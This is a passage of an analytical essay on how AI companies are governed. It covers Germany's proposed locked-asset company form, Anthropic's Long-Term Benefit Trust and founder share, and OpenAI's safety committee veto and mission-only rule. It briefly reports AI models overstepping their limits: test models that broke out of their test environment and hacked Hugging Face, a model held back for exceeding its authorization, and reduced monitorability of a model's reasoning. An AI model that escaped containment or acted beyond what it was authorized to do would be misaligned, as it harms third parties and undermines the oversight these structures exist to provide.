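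In 2020, academics drafted a first version of a German law for companies with locked assets, and in March 2026 the justice and finance ministries published a framework for it, BMJV's *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). A company of this type could never pay out its profits or assets. Members would join in person, could not sell or bequeath their membership, and would get back at most what they had put in. Normally each member would have one vote. Executives could not receive performance pay, and lenders could not take a share of profits. No vote could remove the ban on payouts, and the company could convert only into a foreign form with a comparable ban. Existing audit associations for cooperatives would check that the company obeyed the ban.

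This lock would remove the personal gain from a hasty release more thoroughly than anything in Delaware law except a charity. It would not put safety first, because a company that has to reinvest every euro can still race its rivals, and its managers may want growth for its own sake. The ministries are still only considering the part that would be most useful to an AI company, an option for founders to add other permanent clauses, for instance on what the company does or whether anyone may sell it. A founder could use it to set a limit on risk that no successor could delete. As the framework describes them, the auditors would check the lock but not such a limit.

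The main objection is about financing. *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), a statement from the German bar association (Deutscher Anwaltverein), warns that the form would make financing harder and that a permanent lock has its own dangers. Beck and colleagues want to allow profit-sharing loans, as long as the lenders get no votes. Such loans might make a locked AI company possible, but they would also bring back investors who gain from an early release. The motion also opposes limiting the form to particular purposes, because companies must be able to change their aims.

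The form does not yet exist. The rest of the government had not agreed to the plan when the two ministers presented it, according to dpa-AFX's *SPD-Minister schlagen neue Form von Unternehmen vor*. Consultations with the federal states and business associations were to come next, followed by a bill. In July 2026 the Greens asked the government to present that bill quickly, and in August the Deutscher Anwaltverein registered objections that still concerned the framework rather than a bill.

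## Appointing the board: Anthropic's trust and founder share

Google could end DeepMind's bid for independence because it owned DeepMind and appointed its directors. Anthropic's founders instead gave the power to elect a majority of its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no part of the company. The directors decide what the company does, and the Trust can replace directors whose decisions it thinks are wrong.

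The trustees can replace a director by agreeing among themselves, without having to win in court. But they choose directors before knowing which decisions the board will face, and they can correct a bad vote only by changing the directors and waiting for the board to vote again.

### The trustees

Anthropic put a forerunner of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. Before the committee was due to elect its first director in 2023, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. In 2023 it created a new class of stock, Class T, for the Trust alone. The Trust held 1,000 of these shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops. The trustees vote the share as a unit, cannot sell it and receive no money from it.

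The Trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a charity. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Morley and colleagues compare this process to the way a hospital's board chooses its own new members.

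Press accounts from autumn 2026 name three trustees: Shah, who remains on the Trust and chairs it; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. None of them made a career in AI safety research.

The trustees have no stake in Anthropic's share price, but Anthropic did not say in its 2023 announcement whether it pays them. A large fee would make them less independent than their lack of stock suggests, though a modest one would matter little, especially since the company cannot refuse to renew a trustee's term.

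### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic's board had five seats in 2023. The Trust could fill one of them at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. A 2024 press report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong discussion, gave July 2024 as the date for the second seat and November 2024 for the third. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with simple governance and needs more checks as its effects on society grow.

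The Trust has been slow to use this power. By 2026 it had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. It filled the fourth in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, but another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops described the board. The Trust's directors then held three of the six filled seats, so the Trust still lacked a majority nearly two years after the planned date.

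### What the trustees can and cannot do

The Trust can elect and remove its directors and ask for information, and it is entitled to advance notice of certain actions that could change the company. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors, or replace them, before the board acts, but it does not give them a veto. Releasing a model to customers while keeping it on Anthropic's own computers is not obviously a transfer, so the notice rule may not cover the decision that matters most for safety. Anthropic's safety policy requires the Trust's approval for some large increases in capability, but the company can rewrite that policy.

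The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson said the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus. Only the board can dismiss the chief executive, so trustees who wanted a new one would have to elect directors who agreed with them.

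Anthropic states in its prospectus that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The Class T share also carries no vote on mergers, shareholder proposals or the election of the other three directors.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that the company wanted stability above all. OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive directly, and did so overnight. Anthropic's trustees would first have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to vote on the dismissal. Hadfield still thought a similar crisis could happen at Anthropic.

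### The founders' share

The Trust was originally going to be the only holder of special powers. The earliest of Anthropic's seven published prospectus drafts contained no founder share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter. A later draft added the single Class F share, which belongs to Founder LLC. Its members are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

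Anthropic's founders took control before any member of the public had bought a share, which mattered legally because buyers knew about that control when they bought. By contrast, the founders of Cloudflare, an internet company, tried to strengthen their control seven years after it went public and ended up in the Delaware Court of Chancery.

The Class F share has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many other shares exist. If Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, the Class F share's votes double too. Each founder also owns ordinary stock, which Financial Express puts at about 3.2% of Class A after the share sale, or 1.6% of all votes. Together, the seven founders have about 22% of Class A and, when they agree, about 61% of all votes.

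Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority directs the Class F share. Any four founders can therefore outvote the other three and every other stockholder combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A holders' votes. For example, if Class A holders prefer one candidate by 70% to 30% for one of the three seats outside the Trust's control, the Class F votes also split 70 to 30 and don't change the result. With seven founders and two candidates, a deadlock requires at least one abstention. Once a founder leaves, the remaining six can split evenly, and outside investors become more likely to decide the election.

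The holders of Class N, the nonvoting stock, include Google and Amazon. When an owner sells Class N stock to an unrelated buyer, it usually becomes Class A stock, which the buyer can vote. Mowshowitz explains that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Those votes expire when the founders' share expires.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the arrangement with the New York Times Company's, where a family trust holds most of the class of stock that elects about 70% of directors. The family owns a valuable stake in the company, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no stake in Anthropic.

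### The fourth Trust seat

News reports disagree about whether the Trust controls four of the seven board seats. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on a September draft of the prospectus, says the Trust elects four directors and the holders of Class F and Class A shares elect three. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which summarises a report on the October filing, says each side elects three. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

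The filing's wording fits the October report better. On its cover, Anthropic counts the Class T directors as a majority of the board but writes that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove them. That word would be unnecessary if the Trust had a free choice in all four seats. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, also describes one of the four seats as "trickier" than the rest. So most likely the seat belongs to the Trust, but the committee can veto who sits in it. Reuters may have left out the condition, or Anthropic may have added it after September.

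On that reading, the Trust alone controls three of the seven seats. It has a working majority only while the fourth seat is held by someone who agrees with the other three and is acceptable to the committee. The Trust needs the committee's consent to dismiss the fourth director, and the committee cannot install its own candidate, so the likely result is a compromise candidate or a long vacancy.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to choose board candidates. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. The nominating committee can limit the Trust's power. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic uses the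 exemption to put a founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

A board normally chooses the members of its committees, so a majority of directors loyal to the Trust could change the nominating committee's members unless the charter forbids it. But that majority would need four votes, and the fourth would have to come from the director the committee had approved.

### A contested vote, seat by seat

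Suppose the board must choose between the immediate release and the three-month delay from the earlier example. The table shows who fills each seat, assuming that the seat Kreps left is the one that needs the committee's consent.

| Seat | Who chooses the director | Director |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Trust | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix |
| 2 | The Trust | Chris Liddell, a former White House official |
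| 3 | The Trust | Vas Narasimhan |
| 4 | The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent | Empty in early October 2026 |
| 5 | Class F and Class A, so in practice the founders | Dario Amodei |
| 6 | Class F and Class A | Daniela Amodei |
| 7 | Class F and Class A | Not yet named in the September draft |

In this example, the directors in seats 1 to 3 want to delay and those in seats 5 to 7 want to release. Real directors might not split this way, since the founders may be more cautious than the directors the Trust chooses.

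| Seat 4 | For delay | For release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled, and the director wants to delay | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| Filled, and the director wants to release | 3 | 4 | Release |
| Empty | 3 | 3 | Depends on the rule for ties |

Before the company went public, its charter let the chief executive break ties, provided the chief executive was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the new charter kept that rule, an empty fourth seat gives Dario Amodei the final decision on the release. Without the rule, a tie stops the release if managers need the board's approval, but not if they may release unless the board objects.

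If the director in seat 4 sides with the founders, the trustees can do little, because the directors they can replace, in seats 1 to 3, already agree with them. If the director in seat 2 had voted for release instead, the trustees could elect a replacement and ask the board to vote again. The threat of removal therefore works on three directors but is weak against the one whose vote is most likely to decide the matter.

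A vote to dismiss Dario Amodei could turn out differently. Amodei would presumably have to stay out of it and could not break a tie. With seat 4 empty, the Trust's three directors could win by 3 to 2, under Delaware's usual voting rules. It could therefore be easier for them to replace the chief executive than to delay one of the company's models. Amodei would keep a seat on the board, because the founders' share fills it. And a legal victory might not last, since Altman was back at OpenAI four days after the board there dismissed him, under pressure from staff and investors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

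Neither the Trust nor the founders can sell the company alone. A merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the stockholders, so a united Trust majority could block it on the board and the founders could block it in the stockholder vote. The two special shares don't check each other this way on releases, because stockholders don't vote on them.

### Directors chosen for the mission, with the usual duties

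Directors chosen by the Trust owe the same balancing duty as directors chosen by the founders. The Trust can choose people who care a great deal about catastrophic risk, but it cannot give them orders. A director who voted for delay only because the trustees demanded it would not have made an informed decision, and might lose the protection that the PBC statute gives to directors who make informed decisions.

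Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that the Trust can hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a point, according to a HeadTopics summary of their work. He gave the example of Twitter's sale, where public benefit corporation status would have let the directors consider more than Elon Musk's price. The directors would still have had to choose to refuse the offer.

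The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they choose also can. Financial Express reports that Hastings holds stock units for 9,410 shares, and that a charitable fund Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock when Anthropic went public. Hastings cannot take money back out of such a fund, so it creates a weaker motive than a personal investment would. But someone who invests charitable money in a company may still want its shares to rise.

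Expertise is a more serious concern. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees can recognise a director with good judgement without understanding how a model works, and a former central banker knows a lot about institutions that must resist short-term pressure. But they also need to notice when a director has accepted a weak safety case. In 2023 they could ask Christiano about this, but now they depend more on outside advisers and what Anthropic tells them.

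According to KSL, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust appointed both, so directors it chose see the evidence first. Both have run large organisations, but neither is an AI specialist, so the committee will depend heavily on the company's own researchers to explain what the tests mean.

The trustees may have less freedom to choose directors than their share implies. loops noticed that Anthropic's charter refers to a Voting Agreement, to which the Trust seems to be a party, and warned that the agreement, then unpublished, might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it does, the Trust's choice could be limited for all four seats, not only the one that needs consent.

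### Founders as stewards

Anthropic defends the founders' share by saying the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have worked together since. As evidence that they will give up revenue, the company cites its decisions to limit access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and not to build image and video generators. The Mythos decision is better evidence, because Anthropic says it skipped the generators both for safety and to save computing power for research, and an ordinary company might save computing power for profit.

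The founders' share protects Anthropic from activist funds like those that complained about Danone's results, because such funds cannot win a stockholder vote against the founders. Anthropic also tells investors that the structure may lead to decisions that hurt the value of their stock. A board that wanted to delay a model would face less pressure from the stock market than it would at most listed companies.

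But outside investors sometimes push for safety over profit. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, shareholder activists raised child safety at annual meetings for years while the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic's founders could defeat a similar proposal just as easily. Their share makes the company's conduct depend on their judgement, whether or not they are more careful than their investors.

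Power at Anthropic is less concentrated than at Meta, because four people have to agree rather than one person deciding alone. But the four are close colleagues, and most of them run parts of the business that the board supervises. Popular AI notes that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but could also leave a small group to make judgements on safety, access and acceptable uses for years. The concern about a small group matters more for the test of independence in the first section, because an independent body should be able to overrule the managers. The Trust can do so only with a director whom a founder-influenced committee has accepted, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust itself.

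The founders' charitable pledges reduce what they personally gain from a higher share price, though they may still want to win the AI race. Their control would also help safety in one realistic case, where the trustees chose conventional business leaders as directors and the founders turned out to be more worried about the risks of AI. A founder who controlled a minority of board seats could then argue for caution and resist a takeover, but could not force the Trust's directors to vote for a delay.

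### OpenAI's Class N stock

OpenAI's PBC uses a simpler form of the same device, in which a special class of stock, Class N, gives the OpenAI Foundation its power over all the directors. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but it is the nonvoting stock of its business partners.) No founder elects a separate group of directors, and no company committee has to consent to a nominee.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
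|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The Trust, four of seven seats, one with a committee's consent; the founders' share decides the other three | The Foundation, all seats |
| Financial stake of the appointing body | None | 26% when the restructuring closed |
| Overlap with the company's board | The trustees are a separate group | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board |

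Formally, the Foundation has much more power. In the contested vote above, it could replace every director who favoured release, so it could always change a board split 3 to 3. But nine people sit on both boards. They would be judging decisions they had made themselves a few days earlier, and replacing the company's directors would mean voting to dismiss themselves. Anthropic's trustees have no past votes to defend, so they are better placed to admit that the board made a mistake.

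The Foundation's equity gives it money of its own and a reason to watch the company closely, but the Foundation also loses money when a delay lowers the value of the stock. With 26% of the equity, it would bear about $156 million of the $600 million cost in the release example, while Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing.

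## A safety veto and a mission-only rule: OpenAI since 2025

Overlapping boards weaken the OpenAI Foundation's power to replace the PBC's directors, but two other safety protections do not depend on that power. The mission-only rule in the PBC's charter limits what directors may consider when they decide safety and security issues. This rule is the closest existing example of a ranking duty among for-profit AI companies. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board can also halt a release.

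OpenAI accepted the safety veto and the mission-only rule in the California memorandum of 27 October 2025, so that the state's Attorney General would not object to its restructuring. Delaware's Attorney General announced parallel commitments the next day.

### What the memorandum requires

Paragraph 8 of the memorandum published by the California Attorney General's Office (2025) sets out the mission-only rule. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On other issues, such as prices or office leases, they have the ordinary balancing duty of PBC directors.

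The paragraph does not define a safety and security issue, but it covers everything that SSC members do in that role. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats this coverage as part of the definition. On that reading, the committee can bring a decision under the mission-only rule by taking it up, and managers cannot exempt a launch date by calling it a marketing question.

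Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC in the Foundation, with powers the nonprofit's board gave it in writing on 15 September 2024. These include overseeing the safety and security "processes and practices" OpenAI uses to develop and deploy models. The PBC and the Foundation must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send California the contract, but it has published neither the contract nor the 2024 document, so outsiders know that the committee has a veto but not which decisions need its approval. The two paragraphs are also somewhat circular, since the mission-only rule covers whatever the committee acts on and the committee may act on safety and security.

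Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if the model meets the risk thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough. This removes a weakness of fixed limits, which give a company no reason to reduce a risk that is already below the ceiling. If the model in the earlier release example carried a 0.4% risk of serious harm and the ceiling were 0.5%, the committee could still require three months of work to reduce the risk to 0.2%.

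Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must be a Foundation director and may not sit on the PBC's board. The first chair under the agreement is Zico Kolter. The chair can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer, and receives whatever the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any further information they get about safety. The chair therefore gets the same safety information as the directors, but has no right to information that managers have kept from the whole board.

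Four other paragraphs support the main two:

| Paragraph | Requirement | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Within a year, a second director besides the SSC's chair serves only on the Foundation's board | Everyone else may serve on both boards |
| 15 | A majority of the PBC's directors are independent, with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement | The PBC's own board decides who qualifies |
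| 17 | The PBC publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | No list of contents |
| 21 | Directors who serve on both boards take yearly training on the duties they owe in each role | The PBC's chief compliance officer helps to give the training |

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same mission-only rule, power to halt a release and rights for the chair. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She said OpenAI had agreed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that safety "will be prioritized".

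Both descriptions go further than the clause, which gives primacy to the mission. A scholar of nonprofit accountability argued in Claims Journal in 2026 that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when the mission does not mention it. OpenAI said in its US tax forms for 2022 that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and dropped "safely" from the form it filed in late 2025.

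The change matters less than it seems, because the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation already had the present wording in 2020. The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles by which it carries out the mission, and one of them is long-term safety. But the PBC's certificate does not include these principles. For that reason, Not For Private Gain concluded in 2025 that the Charter's best-known promise, to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, does not legally bind the company.

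### One release under the rule

Suppose OpenAI had the model in the release example, where a three-month delay cuts the risk of serious harm from 1% to 0.2% and costs $600 million in profit.

OpenAI's staff test the model first. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leaders then brief the SSC. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), which made the SSC an independent oversight committee, said they would brief it on safety evaluations for "major model releases" (quoted in a news report by Peters). The committee's evidence therefore comes mostly from the people who built the model, and managers could classify a new model as an update rather than a "major" release. Kolter's seat as an observer gives the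 committee a second source, and it can refuse to finish its review until it gets more data.

The committee's members are directors of a charity, so they owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public. They should give no weight to the $600 million in profit, but they may count the model's benefits to users, because users are part of humanity. Suppose, again with invented figures, that getting the model three months earlier is worth $300 million to users beyond what they pay. Delay lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points, so it serves the mission only if the harm would exceed $37.5 billion. Directors who gave equal weight to profit, users and potential victims would wait only if the harm would exceed $112.5 billion. If the harm would be $20 billion, the mission-only rule permits immediate release, but a rule that put safety first would require delay.

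The mission-only rule excludes investors' interests and leaves directors to balance the benefits to humanity against the dangers, without fixed weights, whereas some exclusion rules leave risk as the only consideration. Directors can still argue that revenue pays for work that serves the mission.

If the committee is not satisfied, it can ask for more information, require particular safeguards or halt the release. If it approves, the PBC's board must still apply the mission-only rule to its own decision. Directors would break the rule if they agreed that waiting was better for humanity but released the model because a rival was about to take their customers.

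The committee's power is less clear before a model reaches the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model can do harm at any of these stages. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Paragraph 9 covers "model development", so the committee can review how OpenAI trains and tests models. But the strongest measure in paragraph 11 is halting a release, so a manager could argue that the committee has no power to stop a training run. Only the unpublished contract would settle the point.

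### Whether a charter can switch off the duty to balance

The PBC statute requires directors to weigh stockholders' financial interests, but OpenAI's charter forbids them to consider those interests on safety issues. A Delaware charter cannot contradict Delaware law, so a stockholder who lost money through a safety delay could ask a court to strike down the clause.

OpenAI and California anticipated the question, because paragraph 8 describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a) of the corporation statute. The argument would be that section 141(a) lets a charter take a whole decision away from the board, so a charter can also rule out one of the board's reasons for a decision.

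A second argument is that the balancing duty concerns how directors manage the company as a whole. Stockholders' interests still count when OpenAI's board sets prices, buys computing power or plans a share sale, so deciding safety questions on the mission alone could be one way of striking the balance. The investors also hold their shares under a charter that contains the clause, so Microsoft, for example, would find it awkward to object to terms on which it received its stock.

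A court might still reject the clause. Section 141(a) is about who runs a company, so it is a less natural basis for changing the duties of directors who keep their powers. Section 365(c) expressly lets a charter change the consequences of failing to balance, but section 365(a), which imposes the balancing duty, has no such language. A judge could infer that the legislature did not mean charters to change the duty itself. Section 365(b) also protects directors decision by decision, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they need to balance only over the company's business as a whole.

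The clause probably has the better chance in court, because the stockholders accepted it and a PBC's directors already serve more than one interest. MPower's case did not involve such a clause, and no court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's.

The uncertainty puts directors in a difficult position. Suppose they delay the model for three months and record that they ignored the $600 million, as the charter requires. If a court later held the clause invalid, their minutes would show that they had failed to balance. A cautious lawyer might advise them to record that they would have delayed even after counting the $600 million, but to prepare that record they would have to consider the money, which the charter forbids. The directors would be fairly safe from paying damages, since the statute does not treat a failure to balance as disloyalty when directors have no conflict of interest, so the more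 likely result is that they lose the clause.

The veto is more legally secure. Since 2024, section 122(18) of the corporation statute has allowed a company to agree with a stockholder that it will seek approval before taking specified actions, and the Foundation is a stockholder. Even if the clause were invalid, SSC members would keep their duty to the mission, because that duty comes from charity law. OpenAI could strengthen the arrangement by putting the veto in the PBC's charter as a limit on the company's power to release a model. This would not conflict with the directors' duty to balance, because it would not change the reasons they may consider.

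### Two boards with nine members in common

In its account of its structure, OpenAI defends the overlap between the boards by saying it wants the mission and commercial success to advance together and wants "to avoid fragmented governance". The mission-only rule gives this defence some support, because on safety a person who sits on both boards owes the same duty to the mission in both roles. On other matters, such as prices or acquisitions, that person owes a duty to the mission on the nonprofit's board and a duty to balance the mission with other interests on the company's board.

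The remaining problem is that directors bring their habits and interests with them. A director who has spent a year approving sales targets will still have them in mind in a committee meeting. The same nine people will also often decide whether something is a safety issue in the first place.

The veto committee's members in September 2024 were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and all but Kolter now sit on both boards. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. If the four 2024 members still serve, three of the five members help run the company whose releases they review, and they can outvote the other two.

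Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial interests in the company or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead Nubank and BNY, banks that are also customers. Customers do not necessarily want hasty releases, though, since a bank suffers if the model it uses misbehaves.

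Investments in OpenAI's suppliers are more worrying, because they gain value as OpenAI expands. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held personal stakes. Paragraph 8 forbids directors to consider such holdings in safety decisions through the words "any other interest", but nobody outside the boardroom can easily check whether directors comply.

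The Foundation has a financial interest of its own. Besides its stock, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that level, the more shares it gets. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC toward speed. The warrant pays nothing for slow and steady growth, so it rewards the Foundation for large gambles, much as OpenAI's old profit cap did.

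Investors who think directors put too much weight on the mission can also try to remove them. A two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove PBC directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. This would be hard without the Foundation's support. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation keeps its 26%, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to agree. If new share issues have cut the Foundation's stake to about 22%, as Not For Private Gain's audit estimates they may have, the figure falls to 86%. The Foundation alone would choose replacements for any directors removed.

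### What the committee has done

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Some evidence appeared in May 2026, when Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk brought against OpenAI's leaders. Kolter said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more data had delayed models many other times, and that the company had never pushed back.

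Kolter's sworn testimony shows that the committee reads what it receives and sometimes makes the company wait. But Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers. The committee has had authority to delay releases since 2024, so the two requests may predate the mission-only rule. The word "requested" also suggests something milder than an order. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

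OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework, the kind of release the veto exists for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes in detail both the stronger safeguards and a decline from the previous model in how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour from its written reasoning. The overview does not mention the SSC, and the public cannot tell whether the committee examined that trade-off closely or accepted management's view.

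Later that month OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had not met the bar for "staying within scope and authorization". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) concludes that leading AI companies resolve every tension in favour of financial interest, and the decision counts against that. It is weaker evidence of the committee's influence, because Jain announced it as the company's own decision. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so a careful company with no mission might have held it back too.

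### The September 2026 audit

Two advocacy groups that had opposed the restructuring, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, published the September audit as part of the Not For Private Gain campaign. The audit relies on public information, so "presumed compliant" often means only that the groups found no sign of a breach.

| Commitment | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-only rule (8) | Potentially noncompliant | The clause is in the charter, but the year's incidents raise doubts about practice |
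| SSC's place and approval right (9) | Presumed compliant | The contract is secret |
| Separate chair with observer rights (10) | Presumed compliant | Kolter remains chair |
| Power to halt releases (11) | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| Staff and resources for the nonprofit (13) | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of dedicated oversight staff |
| Second Foundation-only director (14) | To be determined | Nobody yet appointed |
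| Independent majority (15) | Potentially noncompliant | Directors' business ties |
| Annual public report (17) | To be determined | None yet published |
| Training in duties (21) | Presumed compliant | No public confirmation |

The verdict on the mission-only rule rests on inference. A serious accident can happen even if a company's directors considered only humanity's interests, so proving a breach would take evidence of why they acted as they did. The groups' stronger complaint is that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the rule covered OpenAI's decision to keep running tests after early warnings in the Hugging Face case, or its contract with the Pentagon. The groups also could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about those warnings. OpenAI has said only that the SSC would oversee the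 investigation afterwards.

The complaint about staff seems the best founded. The SSC consists of part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees, and the Foundation hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This description is hard to reconcile with a memorandum under which the nonprofit supervises the PBC's safety work.

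The Foundation could solve this on its own. Under paragraph 13, the PBC must supply the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable. The Foundation also planned to spend at least $1 billion on grants within a year, so it could afford its own experts. If the committee lacks staff, it is because the Foundation's directors have not insisted on having them.

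OpenAI met one of the open commitments soon after the audit by appointing Christiano to the Foundation's board on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and sits on the PBC's board only as a non-voting observer. The Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum. That is accurate about the number of directors but undervalues the choice, because the committee gained a second member who can judge the technical evidence without relying on management's summary, and who has no vote on the PBC's board to defend.

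The first annual report was due around the end of October 2026, if the year runs from the restructuring. The audit had called on OpenAI to use it to define safety and security issues, disclose when the SSC had intervened, and give the committee's staff numbers and budget. It also called for confirmation that the committee's contractual rights would survive a public share offering. A report may exist, but it was not easy to find in early December, which is a poor sign because it has to be fully public.

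ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that Bonta accused the company of having an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the state proved that this culture extended to the boardroom, it would have shown conduct that the mission-only rule forbids.

After the state filed its suit, OpenAI announced that it would accept more outside scrutiny. It signed agreements that will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to unreleased models, training data and internal discussions. OpenAI presented the plan partly as a way to meet its commitments under a White House accord. The evaluators could supply much of the expertise the SSC lacks if they reported to it directly, but the published plan describes reports to the public and to OpenAI's own researchers.

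## Who can amend or cancel the arrangement

OpenAI's safety veto, its mission-only rule and the Trust's seats at Anthropic are all terms in documents that somebody can change. The people a term restrains will most want to remove it when it is about to cost them a lot of money, so the strength of a safety commitment depends largely on how hard it is to remove by the easiest route.

### The ways out under Delaware law

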